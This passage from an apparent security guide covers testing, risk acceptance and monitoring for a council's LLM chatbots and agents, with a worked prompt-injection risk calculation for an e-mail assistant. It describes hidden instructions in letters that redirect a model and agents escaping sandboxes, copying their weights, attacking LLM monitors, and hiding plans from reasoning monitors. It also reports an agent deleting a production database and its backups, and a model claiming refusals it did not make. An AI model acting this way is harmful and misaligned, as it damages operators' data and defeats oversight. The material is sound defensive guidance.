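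Waiting for approval is riskier in cyber defence. A companion paper from the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) warns that attackers increasingly use AI to develop attacks faster and launch them at scale. A defender who waits for a person to approve every response may act too late. Many useful responses are reversible, so an agent can take them without approval. For example, it can disconnect a suspicious laptop for ten minutes, and an administrator can reconnect it if the alarm was false. Deleting the laptop's files is harder to undo, and an organisation can require approval for that without slowing the first response.

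## Testing, accepting the remaining risk and operating the system

The council has chosen safeguards for its two chatbots and its planning agent, but has only estimated how well they work. It has to test them before release. Somebody then has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and the council has to notice when a later change makes that decision out of date.

### Turning the threat list into tests

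Each risk on the council's list describes something that shouldn't happen. The team can try to make it happen on a copy of the application that contains only invented cases. It should set the condition for release beforehand, for the same reason that management sets the acceptance criteria before the analysis. Part of the plan might look like this:

| Risk | Test | Condition for release |
|---|---|---|
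| R4, the chatbot invents a deadline | Ask 300 questions to which the planning department has written the answers | No wrong deadline, though the chatbot may say it doesn't know |
| R25, a resident obtains another applicant's file | Log in as one applicant and ask for another's documents | The search never returns a passage from the other file |
| R28, a letter changes a case's status | Put 50 different instructions in letters and run each 20 times | No unauthorised change in the database |
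| R28, a letter distorts a summary | Hide an instruction not to mention a missing fire certificate | The officer's screen still lists the certificate as missing |
| R1, the supplier withdraws the model | Disconnect the model for an afternoon | Officers can still process applications |

The team should check the test's result in the database and the mail server's log, because the chatbot's reply is poor evidence of what the system did. A model may write that it has refused an instruction after calling the tool, or that it has approved a case when it has no tool for approving cases.

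The easiest tests to run leave out the LLM. A developer can send forged requests, such as a change to a case outside the officer's area, straight to the code that checks authorisation. This shows what would happen if the model followed an attacker's instructions completely. The code gives the same result every time, so a failure points to a mistake that someone can find and correct.

Tests that include the LLM need to be repeated, because the LLM can respond differently to the same letter. If an instruction works one time in ten, a single run has a 90 per cent chance of missing it. The chance that every run misses it falls to 35 per cent with ten runs and about 4 per cent with thirty.

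Fixed tests only cover attacks the team has thought of, so the agencies also ask for red teaming. The BSI recommended it in 2023, and the five-country guide on agents includes it in the development phase. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) asks developers to attack their control measures before deploying them, using both people and AI systems. It advises using AI attackers only where an action outside the agreed scope couldn't harm critical systems.

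It makes sense for the council to run red-team tests before the first release and again whenever it plans to give the agent more rights. It should tell the red team which safeguards it uses, because real attackers will adapt to them.

### What a pass is worth

Suppose the red team tries 100 different malicious letters and none succeeds. Even if each had a 3 per cent chance of success, this would happen about 5 per cent of the time. As a rule of thumb, after n failures and no successes, the council can be 95 per cent confident only that:

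success rate < 3 ÷ n

The council guessed earlier that it might receive twenty malicious letters a year. If the chatbot reads them all, a success rate of 3 per cent would mean 0.6 successful attacks a year, which is a medium frequency on the BSI's scale. To support a rating of rare, the team would need to see attacks fail with about 300 different letters. Running one letter 300 times only measures how well the model resists that letter.

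The calculation also holds only if the test letters resemble the ones attackers will send, which nobody can check in advance. A pass is good evidence about the attacks the team tried but weak evidence about others. For example, a team that tested only typed letters in English has learned little about scanned drawings or letters in Polish.

The test record therefore has to describe the limits of the test as well as its result. A useful one contains:

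- the versions of the model, system prompt, tools and filters, and the access rights during the test;
- the exact inputs, including files, and how often the team ran each one;
- what the application did, according to the database and mail logs;
- who attacked it, for how long, and what they knew about the safeguards;
- the kinds of attack nobody tried;
- each failure, the correction and the result of the repeated test.

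### Accepting the remaining risk

The council can't wait until no risk is left, since Alt and colleagues attribute part of it to the models themselves.

The person who accepts a risk should be responsible for the damage and have the power to stop the application. For wrong planning advice, that person is probably the head of planning. The council's policy could allow only its chief executive to accept high risks. The developer and the supplier can explain a risk, but neither should accept it for the council. The US agencies set a similar rule for developers of advanced agents. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, training runs, evaluations and deployments should start or resume only if senior leadership is satisfied with the risk.

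Much of the harm would fall on residents, who have no part in the decision. The head of planning can accept that officers will lose time correcting summaries, but accepting the risk doesn't remove an applicant's right to data protection or a neighbour's right to object. The record should therefore name the people who would be harmed.

The record for a small risk can be very short. The BSI used an LLM to help translate its catalogue into English, and Alt and colleagues explain in a note why they considered this acceptable. The BSI was going to publish the text anyway, so the LLM couldn't expose anything confidential, and the BSI proofread the translation for invented content.

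The council's entry for distorted summaries needs more. With invented figures, it might read:

> **Risk:** A letter makes the chatbot leave a problem out of a summary (R28). The harm would fall on neighbours and future occupants.
> **Evidence:** The chatbot distorted 14 summaries in 1,000 test runs with 50 different instructions. Nobody tested drawings.
> **Safeguards:** Officers see a list of missing documents from the database and read the original letters before a decision.
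> **Rating:** The risk is low, based on medium frequency and limited damage. It would be medium if attacks were one class more frequent.
> **Alternative rejected:** Officers would read all letters without summaries, which would take about 400 hours a year.
> **Decision:** The head of planning accepted the risk until 1 September, for typed letters only.

The last line narrows the chatbot's use by excluding summaries of drawings, which the team hasn't tested. The council can also limit an application to fewer users, less sensitive data or fewer tools, which is often better than adding another safeguard to a feature hardly anyone needs.

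Sometimes removing one function is enough. The council rated invented deadlines as a high risk. If the chatbot still gets some deadlines wrong after several corrections, ordinary code can show deadlines from a table that the planning department maintains, while the chatbot answers other questions.

The council should drop the LLM if the risk stays above its limit, which the NCSC also expects for some uses, or if the safeguards take more time or money than the application saves. For example, an officer who needs six minutes to check an answer they could write in five saves no time by using the chatbot. The application shouldn't go into service unless someone with the necessary authority accepts the risk.

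### Logs, alarms and a way to stop

Suppose an officer finds that case 2417 is marked as complete although a certificate is missing. With suitable logs, the council could trace the change like this:

1. The database log shows that the planning agent made the change at 10:42 and gives a request number.
2. The request number leads to the tool call and the result of the authorisation check.
3. The tool call leads to the session, with the model version and the complete prompt.
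4. The prompt lists the source of every passage in it, including a letter that contains a hidden instruction.
5. A search for that letter's number finds two other sessions that read it.

The log proves that the letter was in the prompt, but not that it caused the change. To test whether it did, the team can run the session several times with and without the letter and compare the results. The comparison may still be inconclusive. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants in a May 2026 NIST workshop described AI incidents as hard to reproduce.

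Complete prompts contain personal data, so the logs need restricted access and a deletion date. Officers must also be able to read them. According to TechInformed, the five-country guide calls for human-readable logs of tool use and a list of the software components an agent relies on. When someone reports a flaw in one of those components, the council can use the list to check whether its agent is affected.

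Ordinary security monitoring may miss an injection because the connections and accounts involved look normal. The council needs alarms for actions that don't fit what the application is supposed to do, such as sending a message to an address that doesn't appear in the case. It can also plant a canary, a decoy that nobody has a legitimate reason to touch, such as an invented case file that no officer has assigned to the agent. If the agent opens that file, something has gone wrong, whatever the cause.

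The council has no established set of alarms to copy. In a NIST report on monitoring AI after deployment, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) describe best practices and validated methods as still at an early stage. The council will have to start with a few thresholds and adjust them when they produce too many false alarms.

Each alarm needs someone who can act on it, including at weekends. The duty officer should be able to switch off one tool without stopping the whole application, for example by cancelling the e-mail credential. Disconnecting one computer may not stop an agent, because it can still have access to other services. The council should practise cutting off access before release and check that officers can continue their work without the agent.

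Backups have to be stored where the agent cannot access them. IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?* describes an agent at PocketOS, a software company for automotive businesses, that ran into mismatched credentials during a routine task and responded by deleting the production database and its backups. The company's chief executive said the agent had blanket permission to run deletion commands without asking anyone.

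An organisation also can't stop an agent it doesn't know about. TechInformed cites a Cloud Security Alliance survey in which 82 per cent of enterprises had unknown AI agents in their systems. The security company Token Security commissioned the survey, so the exact figure deserves some caution, but searching for unregistered agents takes little effort.

### When to reopen the analysis

As Edwards reports, the five-country guide tells organisations to assess agents continuously against changing threats. A small council can't repeat the whole analysis every week, but it can decide in advance which events reopen which part:

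| Event | What the team should redo |
|---|---|
| New model version | The tests that include the LLM, because the old results describe another model |
| New tool or wider rights | The damage ratings and the authorisation tests |
| New data source or kind of document | The inventory, starting with who can write to the source |
| Newly published attack | The frequency rating, after trying the attack on the test copy |
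| New group of users | The damage ratings and the access rights |
| Incident or near miss | The affected ratings, and a replay of the event against the corrected system |

If the supplier of a hosted model lets customers stay on a fixed version, the council can test a new version before switching to it. Otherwise, it should run a small set of tests every night and investigate when the results change. Each risk acceptance should also expire on a fixed date, in case nobody notices an event that should prompt a review.

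### The US practices of October 2026

On 16 October 2026, NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for incidents in which AI agents break the operator's rules on their own. That summer, several leading AI companies had said their models had escaped from test environments. In *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, Johnson (2026) calls the document the federal government's most detailed cybersecurity guidance on sandboxes for model tests.

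The agencies write "super intelligence", or SI, where most people would write AI, because an executive order told federal agencies to use that term, as Executive Gov explains. The term doesn't limit the practices to machines cleverer than people. The practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, but they may also apply to organisations that use such agents.

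The agencies define an "SI control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. "Uninstructed" means neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action. If a malicious letter makes the council's agent approve a case, the agencies would not treat the injection's effects as primarily a control incident. If the agent deletes a neighbour's objection so that it can finish the file, that could be a control incident. A near miss is an event that didn't become an incident but presented a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

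The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes the measures under each practice. The main ones are:

| Stage | Practice | Main measures |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls | Give agents minimal access, use each test environment only once, restrict network connections and build a quick way to stop agents |
| Prepare | 2. Readiness of the organisation | Set severity scores, hold drills, accept reports from outsiders, use external auditors and assess the risk before each start |
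| Detect | 3. Monitoring | Watch the agent's reasoning and outputs, the software around it, the host computer and the network |
| Detect | 4. Secure monitors | Keep agents away from monitors and logs, and red-team the monitors |
| Respond | 5. Evidence | Preserve the model, its environment, time-stamped logs and refused tool calls |
| Respond | 6. Shutdown | Stop the affected agents automatically, pause similar ones, cancel credentials and remove back doors |
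| Recover | 7. Containment before restart | Rebuild from verified copies, check every safeguard and document the residual risk |
| Report | 8. Affected parties | Notify everyone whose systems the agent compromised, and share timelines and transcripts |
| Report | 9. Government | Meet legal reporting duties, then voluntarily share incidents and near misses |
| Report | 10. The public | Share details where appropriate, as early as feasible |

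Many of these measures are ordinary security practice, but the agencies assume a more capable opponent inside the system than most operators do. They tell developers to expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations frequently, and to watch for ways an agent could copy its own weights (the numbers a model learns in training) or run a model without monitoring. An agent that did either might keep running after its developer shut down the original.

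The monitors may be LLMs that read the agent's output, so an agent could attack them with text. The agencies therefore want developers to treat that output as a possible exploit. When investigators use AI to examine an incident, they should have people verify the key facts and cross-check with models from outside the agent's family, which are less likely to share its faults.

Before a restart, developers should check that the stronger controls would have caught the incident, for instance by replaying the agent's actions. If the incident happened during training, the recovery must not reinforce the behaviour or make it harder to detect. For example, if a developer penalises a model whenever a monitor finds a forbidden plan in its reasoning, the model could learn to stop writing such plans down while still carrying them out.

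Organisations should score the severity of incidents, but the agencies list severity scores among the areas for future work, so two developers may still rate the same escape differently. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), announced on 2 November, also lists an update to the agency's general incident guidance as future work. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* says NIST is considering guidance with one part on cybersecurity incidents and possibly another on misuse, malfunctions and unintended actions.

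### The objection about victims

The practices are mostly for the organisation that runs the agent. In an opinion piece of 3 December, *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Ariel Parnes (2026) objects that these practices leave victims dangerously exposed. Parnes is co-founder and chief operating officer of Mitiga, which sells detection and response services and could profit if potential victims bought more protection.

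The agencies advise developers to provide a channel for reports from affected outsiders and to notify even organisations whose systems an agent used only on its way to another target. But these measures depend on the developer noticing the incident and choosing to follow voluntary advice. Until the developer notifies it, a victim may have only its own logs and may not know that the intruder was an AI agent.

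Some evidence suggests that victims could wait a long time for a warning. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports on 59 public incidents collected by the company Manifold Security. The median time from an agent's first action to disclosure was 70 days. Only 24 per cent of the incidents came with a full account of the root cause, and 12 per cent with the exact model and version. Manifold sells security for AI, its list contains only incidents that became public, and companies may have told victims privately before publishing anything. Even so, the figures support Parnes's concern more than they support relying on developers for prompt warnings.

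The council could be a victim even if it runs no agents itself. Its incident plan should therefore include a public contact address, a quick way to cancel its own credentials, and logs that don't depend on what another company is willing to disclose.

### Which parts are legal duties

The US practices are voluntary, though the National Law Review expects them to become a benchmark for judging whether a company acted reasonably. In the European Union, three laws already turn parts of the agencies' advice into duties or will do so soon:

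| Law | Who has the duty | What the law requires | From when |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment; 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturers of products with digital elements for the EU market | Reports on actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents | 11 September 2026; most other duties from 11 December 2027 |
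| NIS2 Directive | Mostly medium-sized and large organisations in listed sectors, such as energy and health | Risk management and reports on significant incidents | When national law takes effect; the deadline for member states was 17 October 2024 |

Article 15 covers attacks that use manipulated inputs to make a model fail, which would include many evasion attacks. A provider is whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. An organisation that builds a high-risk application for its own use can therefore be a provider. The council's planning chatbot probably isn't high-risk, but an LLM that ranked applicants for council jobs would be. The dates in the table are later than the original ones because of an amendment that took effect in July 2026 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*).

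Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a manufacturer must give an early warning of an actively exploited vulnerability within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. Constantin (2026), in *The hardest AI security problems*, gives the maximum fine as 15 million euros or 2.5 per cent of worldwide turnover. She points out that the law governs products, not the way an organisation deploys an agent. If the council gives a sound product too many rights, the resulting damage doesn't by itself oblige the manufacturer to report a vulnerability.

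NIS2 relates most directly to risk analysis. Organisations it covers must have policies on risk analysis, secure their supply chains and check whether their security measures work. Their management must approve and oversee these measures, so it can't leave the decision to accept risk entirely to the IT department. After a significant incident, whether or not an LLM caused it, the organisation must send an early warning within 24 hours and a notification within 72 hours. Germany's implementing law took effect on 6 December 2025. Member states can choose whether to include local authorities, so a council has to check its national law.

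An older law, the General Data Protection Regulation, may matter most for the council. It has applied since May 2018. If the chatbot shows one applicant's file to another applicant, that is a personal data breach under the regulation. The council must notify the data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk. The duty officer who switches off the chatbot on a Saturday therefore also needs to know whom to call about a breach.

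## A worked risk analysis of an e-mail assistant

This example uses an invented city authority that pays housing benefit and wants an LLM application to help answer its e-mail. All figures about the city are assumptions that a real authority would have to replace with its own figures. Measured figures have a named source.

### The original plan

The city receives an assumed 500,000 e-mails a year from tenants, landlords and advice centres. Under the plan, the application passes each e-mail to a model that runs on a supplier's computers. The model can search all the case files (an assumed 40,000) and a store of office guidance, draft a reply and send it. Clerks handle only the e-mails that the model passes to them.

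The files contain incomes, bank details and home addresses, including the addresses of people hiding from a violent former partner. Anyone with an e-mail account can write to the model, and its reply goes back to them, so an attacker can get data out in the reply without needing an image or a link. The plan therefore meets all three conditions for serious damage.

Management defines the damage classes before the analysis begins. Damage is considerable if an outsider obtains another person's file, or if a resident permanently loses money or a right. It is limited if the city can correct the mistake, or if senders learn something from their own file that the city would normally withhold. The head of housing benefit may accept low risks, but only the chief executive may accept higher ones. Under a similar rule in the BSI's standard, an organisation accepts low risks in principle and others only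 in exceptional cases.

### Five threats

The BSI advises teams to make its elementary threats more specific before they look for new general ones. A leak through a malicious mail is a form of G 0.19, the disclosure of sensitive information, and a poisoned document store is a form of G 0.22, the manipulation of information. The city rates its five threats with the planning council's matrix. All the frequencies and damage classes are assumptions:

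| Threat | Rating under the original plan | Chosen safeguards | Rating with the safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect injection leaks case data | Medium frequency, considerable damage: medium risk | Remove the right to send; give the model only the case at hand | Medium frequency, limited damage: low risk |
| Wrong advice | Very frequent, considerable damage: very high risk | Have code fill in deadlines and amounts; have a clerk check each draft; correct the consequences of mistakes | Frequent, limited damage: medium risk |
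| Disclosure to the supplier | Rare, considerable damage: medium risk | Forbid storage and training in the contract; remove account numbers | Rare, considerable damage: medium risk |
| Poisoned document store | Rare, considerable damage: medium risk | Have two people approve each change; compare the store with the approved version every day | Rare, limited damage: low risk |
| Runaway cost | Frequent, limited damage: medium risk | Cap daily spending; ignore automatic replies | Frequent, negligible damage: low risk |

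Wrong advice has the highest rating under the original plan. The city assumes that it receives 100,000 e-mails a year about deadlines or amounts and that the model gets one answer in 1,000 wrong, so 100 replies a year would be wrong. It assumes that five of these would still reach residents with the safeguards in place. Where the law allows, the city can limit the damage by accepting a late application if it gave the resident the wrong deadline. The remaining risk is medium. If clerks get one answer in 10,000 wrong without the assistant, residents already receive ten wrong answers a year, and the chief executive would have a good reason to accept the risk.

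The safeguards don't change the rating for disclosure to the supplier. The city assumes one incident in twenty years. Its contract can forbid the supplier from storing the e-mails, but an intruder in the supplier's systems could still read new ones as they arrive, about 2,000 each working day. The chief executive also has to decide on this risk.

For the document store, the team imagines that someone changes an income limit in the office guidance. If one mail in 100 depends on that limit, the assistant writes 20 wrong replies a day, or 600 in thirty working days. A daily comparison would keep the number of wrong replies to about 20, and the city could write to each affected resident.

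The assistant and another organisation's automatic reply could keep answering each other, causing runaway cost. At an assumed 2 cents a mail and one mail a second, this loop would cost about 1,700 euros a day. A daily cap of 100 euros would stop it after 83 minutes, and clerks would answer the rest of that day's mail themselves. The assistant can't start such a loop if it can't send mail, but the city keeps the cap in case someone floods the assistant with messages. The BSI gives purely financial damage as one reason to transfer a risk, so the city could also ask the supplier to bear any cost above the cap.

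### Calculating the first threat

The city assumes that one e-mail in 20,000 contains a prompt injection aimed at case data. It also assumes that 2 per cent of these attempts succeed, meaning that the model sends data from someone else's file to the attacker.

hostile mails per year = 500,000 ÷ 20,000 = 25

expected successes per year = 25 × 0.02 = 0.5

chance of at least one success in a year = 1 − 0.98^25 ≈ 40%

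The frequency class depends on the expected number of successes. At 0.5 a year, the city would expect one leak every two years, which is a medium frequency. Suppose the city now adds a filter that halves the success rate, or that one persistent attacker brings the number of attempts to 200 a year:

| Assumed situation | Attempts | Success rate | Expected successes per year | Chance of at least one | Frequency class | Risk with considerable damage |
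|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original plan | 25 | 2% | 0.5 | 40% | Medium | Medium |
| With the filter | 25 | 1% | 0.25 | 22% | Medium | Medium |
| Persistent attacker | 200 | 2% | 4 | 98% | Frequent | High |
| Persistent attacker, with the filter | 200 | 1% | 2 | 87% | Frequent | High |

The filter doesn't change the frequency class in either situation. With 25 attempts, it reduces the expected leaks from one every two years to one every four, which is still in the BSI's medium class. The persistent attacker is more likely than not to have succeeded by the 35th mail without the filter and by the 69th with it, and sending 34 more mails takes little extra effort.

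A filter would have to stop 60 per cent of the successful attacks to bring the frequency down to once in five years. That frequency is the limit between the BSI's "rare" and "medium" classes and fits both definitions, so the city should decide in advance which class to use. The choice doesn't affect the risk rating, because considerable damage means a medium risk in both classes.

### Is 2 per cent plausible?

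*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a public contest with a setting close to the city's plan. Participants wrote e-mails to a simulated e-mail assistant and tried to make it send a message without authorisation. An e-mail succeeded only if the assistant retrieved it, the defences failed to detect it and the assistant called its sending tool with the right details. In one scenario, the message the assistant sent also had to contain a profit forecast from another e-mail. The 839 participants made 461,640 attempts.

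The paper supports several different success rates. Applied to the city's assumed 25 hostile mails a year, they would give:

| Measured result | Success rate | Expected successes per year | Frequency class |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 3,000 of 208,095 distinct contest mails triggered the tool and got past the defences | 1.4% | 0.4 | Medium |
| 10 of 500 newly generated attacks worked against GPT-5.2 | 2% | 0.5 | Medium |
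| 90 of the same 500 attacks worked against GPT-5.4-mini | 18% | 4.5 | Frequent |
| Contest attacks replayed against GPT-5 mini | 47% | 11.8 | Frequent |

So 2 per cent is plausible for a model that resists well, but the city could be wrong by a factor of nine if its supplier uses a weaker one. The city's rate could be lower than the contest's because participants learned after each attempt which parts of the attack had worked, and failed attempts had no consequences. Most of them were therefore probably better prepared than someone who writes to a housing office. The rate could also be higher, because participants never saw the assistant's answers, which the city's original plan would send straight to the attacker.

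The city has even less evidence for its assumption that one mail in 20,000 is hostile. According to Presse Augsburg's *BSI-Bericht*, the agency's latest annual report counts municipalities among the especially vulnerable targets. It would therefore be unwise to assume that nobody will attack, but the city can't estimate the number of attackers from this finding.

### Deciding on the filter

The effect of a real filter can be roughly estimated from the contest, where text classifiers recognised 60 to 68 per cent of the attacks. If they stopped the same share of successful attacks at the city, the expected leaks would fall to between 0.16 and 0.2 a year, just low enough for the rare class. The filter could be somewhat more effective than this, because Abdelnabi and colleagues found that detected attacks had triggered the tool more often than undetected ones.

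The drawback is false alarms. The organisers set their classifiers to flag fewer than 5 per cent of harmless mails. At 5 per cent, the city would get about 25,000 false alarms a year and 15 to 17 correct ones. If each false alarm took two minutes to check, clerks would spend more than 800 hours a year on them, and the risk would still be medium.

A second LLM that judged the mails did much better, recognising 99.4 per cent of the attacks. But participants adapted to it and needed only five to six times as many attempts as they had against the text classifiers, so the detection rate doesn't mean that successful attacks would become more than a hundred times rarer. The city decides to prepare and test such a judge but leave it switched off for now.

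### Removing the right to send and the access to other cases

The city then changes the plan. Ordinary code finds the case number in the mail, opens the matching file and gives the model only the mail, that file and the office guidance. The model writes its draft in plain text, so the draft can't include an image that leaks data. A clerk reads the draft before sending it, and the mail program takes the recipient's address from the file.

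The model may follow instructions in a hostile e-mail as often as before, so the team leaves the frequency at 0.5 a year. This estimate is cautious because it assumes that clerks never notice a manipulated draft. But the worst likely result is now that senders receive an internal note from their own file. This reduces the damage from considerable to limited, and the risk from medium to low. With 200 attempts a year, the frequency would still be classed as frequent, but the risk would be medium instead of high.

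The city needs both restrictions. If the assistant could send mail to any address, an attacker could quote another tenant's case number and have the assistant send him that tenant's data. If it could search every file, a draft could contain a stranger's bank details, and a busy clerk might overlook them. Taking the address from the file also protects against forged senders, since the reply goes to the real tenant. This works only if clerks don't change the address on file merely because an e-mail asks them to.

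If we assume that a clerk needs one minute to read each draft, the restrictions require more than 8,300 hours of checking a year, or about five full-time jobs. Writing the replies without the assistant would take about 33,300 hours, assuming four minutes each, so the city still saves 25,000. Somebody will probably suggest saving the other 8,300 by restoring the assistant's right to send e-mails. The city should keep the risk calculation on file for that discussion, because it shows that the change would raise the risk even if the assistant had made no mistakes until then.

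### The acceptance record

The BSI wants organisations to keep watching risks that are acceptable now but will probably grow, and to prepare further safeguards in advance. The leak is such a risk because attempts could increase quickly once someone publishes a working method. Presse Augsburg reports that the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and its first known exploitation fell to eight days in the second quarter of 2026. The figure covers software flaws in general, but a city that reviewed its assistant only once a year could miss a rise in attempts for months.

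The record for the first threat could read:

A hostile mail could make the assistant put information from the sender's file into a draft, which a clerk then sends. This risk is rated low, based on medium frequency and limited damage, on the assumption that the city receives 25 hostile mails a year, 2 per cent of them succeed, and the model can read only one case file at a time. The assistant can be released only if no more than 10 of 500 different test mails succeed and the access code refuses every request for another file. As a prepared safeguard, a second LLM can check incoming mail if the logs contain more than four suspected attacks in a month. The head of housing benefit accepts the risk for twelve months, or until someone publishes an attack that works against this model.

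Of the assumptions, the success rate is the most likely to reverse this decision. With limited damage, the risk stays low as long as the city expects no more than one successful attack a year. At 25 hostile mails a year, that allows a success rate of at most 4 per cent, only twice the assumed value. The number of hostile mails could also double before the rating changed, but the city can't measure that number before release.

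The assumption about file access also matters. If the model could read other files, the damage would again be considerable, and the risk would be at least medium at any frequency. But the city can test and correct its own access code, while the success rate depends on the supplier's model, which the city can't repair.

This is why the record specifies 500 test mails. If ten of them succeed, the city can be 95 per cent confident that the true success rate is below about 3.4 per cent, at least for mails like those in the test. If 90 succeed, as happened with GPT-5.4-mini, the city would expect 4.5 successful attacks a year. The risk would then be medium unless clerks caught more than three quarters of the manipulated drafts. The head of housing benefit could not accept a medium risk, so the city would have to try another model, show that the second LLM stops enough attacks, or ask the chief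 executive for an exception.

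## How agency guidance compares with industry frameworks

Industry frameworks help with parts of the analysis, and some cover threats missing from the BSI's catalogue. But if a supplier tells the city that its e-mail assistant follows the OWASP Top 10, or a consultant suggests certification under ISO/IEC 42001, that doesn't settle whether the head of housing benefit can accept the risk of a leak.

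### The OWASP Top 10 for LLM applications

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) is a non-profit foundation known for its ranked lists of software risks. In August 2026 it published the third edition of its list for LLM applications, which OWASP (2026) says hundreds of specialists developed. Each entry explains a risk and gives attack scenarios and countermeasures. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security company's blog post, gives the old and new ranks:

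| Rank in 2026 | Rank in 2025 | Risk | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Prompt injection | Text makes the model follow an attacker's instructions |
| 2 | 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | Confidential data reaches someone who shouldn't have it |
| 3 | 6 | Excessive agency | The application has more tools, rights or independence than it needs |
| 4 | 3 | Supply chain | A component from outside is compromised or unreliable |
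| 5 | 4 | Data and model poisoning | An attacker corrupts the model or its data |
| 6 | 10 | Unbounded consumption | Requests use up money or computing capacity |
| 7 | 9 | Misinformation | A wrong but credible answer influences a decision or action |
| 8 | 7 | Hidden context exposure | A user obtains the system prompt, tool descriptions or other hidden text |
| 9 | 8 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | The document search has a flaw that an attacker can exploit |
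| 10 | 5 | Improper output handling | Another program uses the model's text without checking it |

Eight of the ten risks on OWASP's list have changed position since the 2025 edition. LLM07, for example, referred to leaked system prompts in 2025 and now refers to misinformation. A team should therefore include the year when it cites OWASP's codes, just as it includes the version when it cites the BSI's.

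Practitioners ranked the risks in earlier editions of the OWASP list by vote alone. Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026) reports that the vote counted for 75 per cent of the 2026 ranking and incident data for the rest. The project collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harm caused by AI. According to ReversingLabs, it then built classifiers, which found 6,639 incidents with enough detail to sort. The project leaders kept the data's weight low because they didn't want "one noisy year of data" to overturn the practitioners' judgement.

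The most useful disagreements between the two sources were about prompt injection and misinformation. Prompt injection would not have made the top ten on incidents alone, according to *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (Coker, 2026). OWASP attributes this to a "defense effect", meaning that teams fight injection so hard that few successful attacks reach a public database. That is plausible, but the data can't confirm it, because the count would also be low if few people attacked, if victims didn't notice, or if databases classified attacks by their result. EchoLeak, for example, could count as prompt injection or as disclosure of sensitive information.

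By contrast, voters ranked misinformation near the bottom, although it ranked near the top in the incident record. That is a reason for a team that has spent all its time on attackers to look again at invented deadlines.

The published order also doesn't show how far apart the risks are, so a reader can't tell whether third place is just behind second or far behind it. A weighted average of ranks would probably not have kept prompt injection first. An entry that came first in the vote and eleventh in the data would average 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5, while sensitive information disclosure, on which Invicti says the vote and the data fully agreed, would average about 2. The project presumably combined scores instead. If so, prompt injection must have won the vote by a wide margin.

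A team also cannot convert the incident data into a frequency class, because nobody knows how many applications the incidents came from. Suppose 600 incidents involved misinformation in a million chatbots and 60 involved excessive agency in ten thousand agents. The incident rate would be ten times higher for the agents, even though misinformation accounted for ten times as many incidents.

The list is more useful for working out how an attack unfolds. DCOD's *OWASP Top 10 LLM 2026* (2026) describes how the project arranges the ten risks in three rings:

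- Entry points are prompt injection, the supply chain and poisoning.
- Amplifiers are hidden context exposure, vector weaknesses, improper output handling and excessive agency.
- Final impacts are disclosure of sensitive information, unbounded consumption and misinformation.

The city's original plan fits this scheme well. A hostile e-mail carries the injection, the assistant's permission to send mail amplifies it, and the impact is that the attacker receives another tenant's bank details. The city removed the amplifier, as OWASP also generally advises. The project leaders tell developers to stop trying to build a model nobody can fool and to design the system so that nothing important breaks when someone fools the model.

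Larry Maccherone, founder of Lumenize, disagrees with the emphasis on restricting agents. He told ReversingLabs that an AI system needs enough freedom to find and repair its own security gaps. He also argued that nobody can approve an agent's behaviour in advance, because the agent produces it anew each time, and that developers should invest in detecting failures quickly. He is right that approvals can't cover every possible plan. But the council's database can reject a request to mark an incomplete file as complete, however the agent arrives at that request. Fast detection wouldn't help much with a leak, because the council can't take the data back.

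### OWASP's list for agents

OWASP published a separate Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025. According to Help Net Security, the project leaders say this list applies once a model can call tools, keep memory between sessions and take actions that have consequences. The entries include hijacked goals, misused tools, poisoned memory, insecure messages between agents and failures that spread from one agent to another. The January 2025 edition of the BSI's catalogue lacks most of these threats.

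The council would use the LLM list for the chatbot that summarises letters and both lists for the planning agent. It is less clear whether the residents' chatbot counts as an agent, because it can send an e-mail but doesn't plan long tasks. Using both lists for it would take the team perhaps an extra afternoon and avoid a debate about definitions.

In September 2026 OWASP (2026) also announced the Agent Control Standard, which an outside party had developed and donated to the project. The standard covers enforcing rules while an agent runs, so it is relevant when a team chooses safeguards, but the team still has to decide which rules to enforce.

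### MITRE ATLAS and Google's Secure AI Framework

MITRE is a US non-profit that runs research centres for the federal government. Its ATLAS knowledge base describes attacks on AI systems by tactic and technique, the format used in ATT&CK, MITRE's older collection for ordinary networks. A tactic is the attacker's goal at a certain stage, such as getting access or taking data out, and a technique is a way of achieving it. ATLAS also has case studies of real attacks and of researchers' demonstrations, and links techniques to possible mitigations.

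This format suits the written scenarios of EBIOS Risk Manager. For a malicious planning letter, the team could write down how the applicant learns what the chatbot reads, how he tests his wording, how the letter gets into the prompt and how data gets out. A red team can then try each step. ATLAS doesn't show how often any of this happens, and it is of little help with mistakes that no attacker caused.

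Google introduced its Secure AI Framework (SAIF) in June 2023 as six broad principles, including extending existing security measures to AI and adapting them as attacks change. Google later added a more practical map of an AI system's components. For each risk, the map shows where it enters, where it becomes visible and where someone can reduce it. It also divides the controls between the company that creates a model and the one that uses it.

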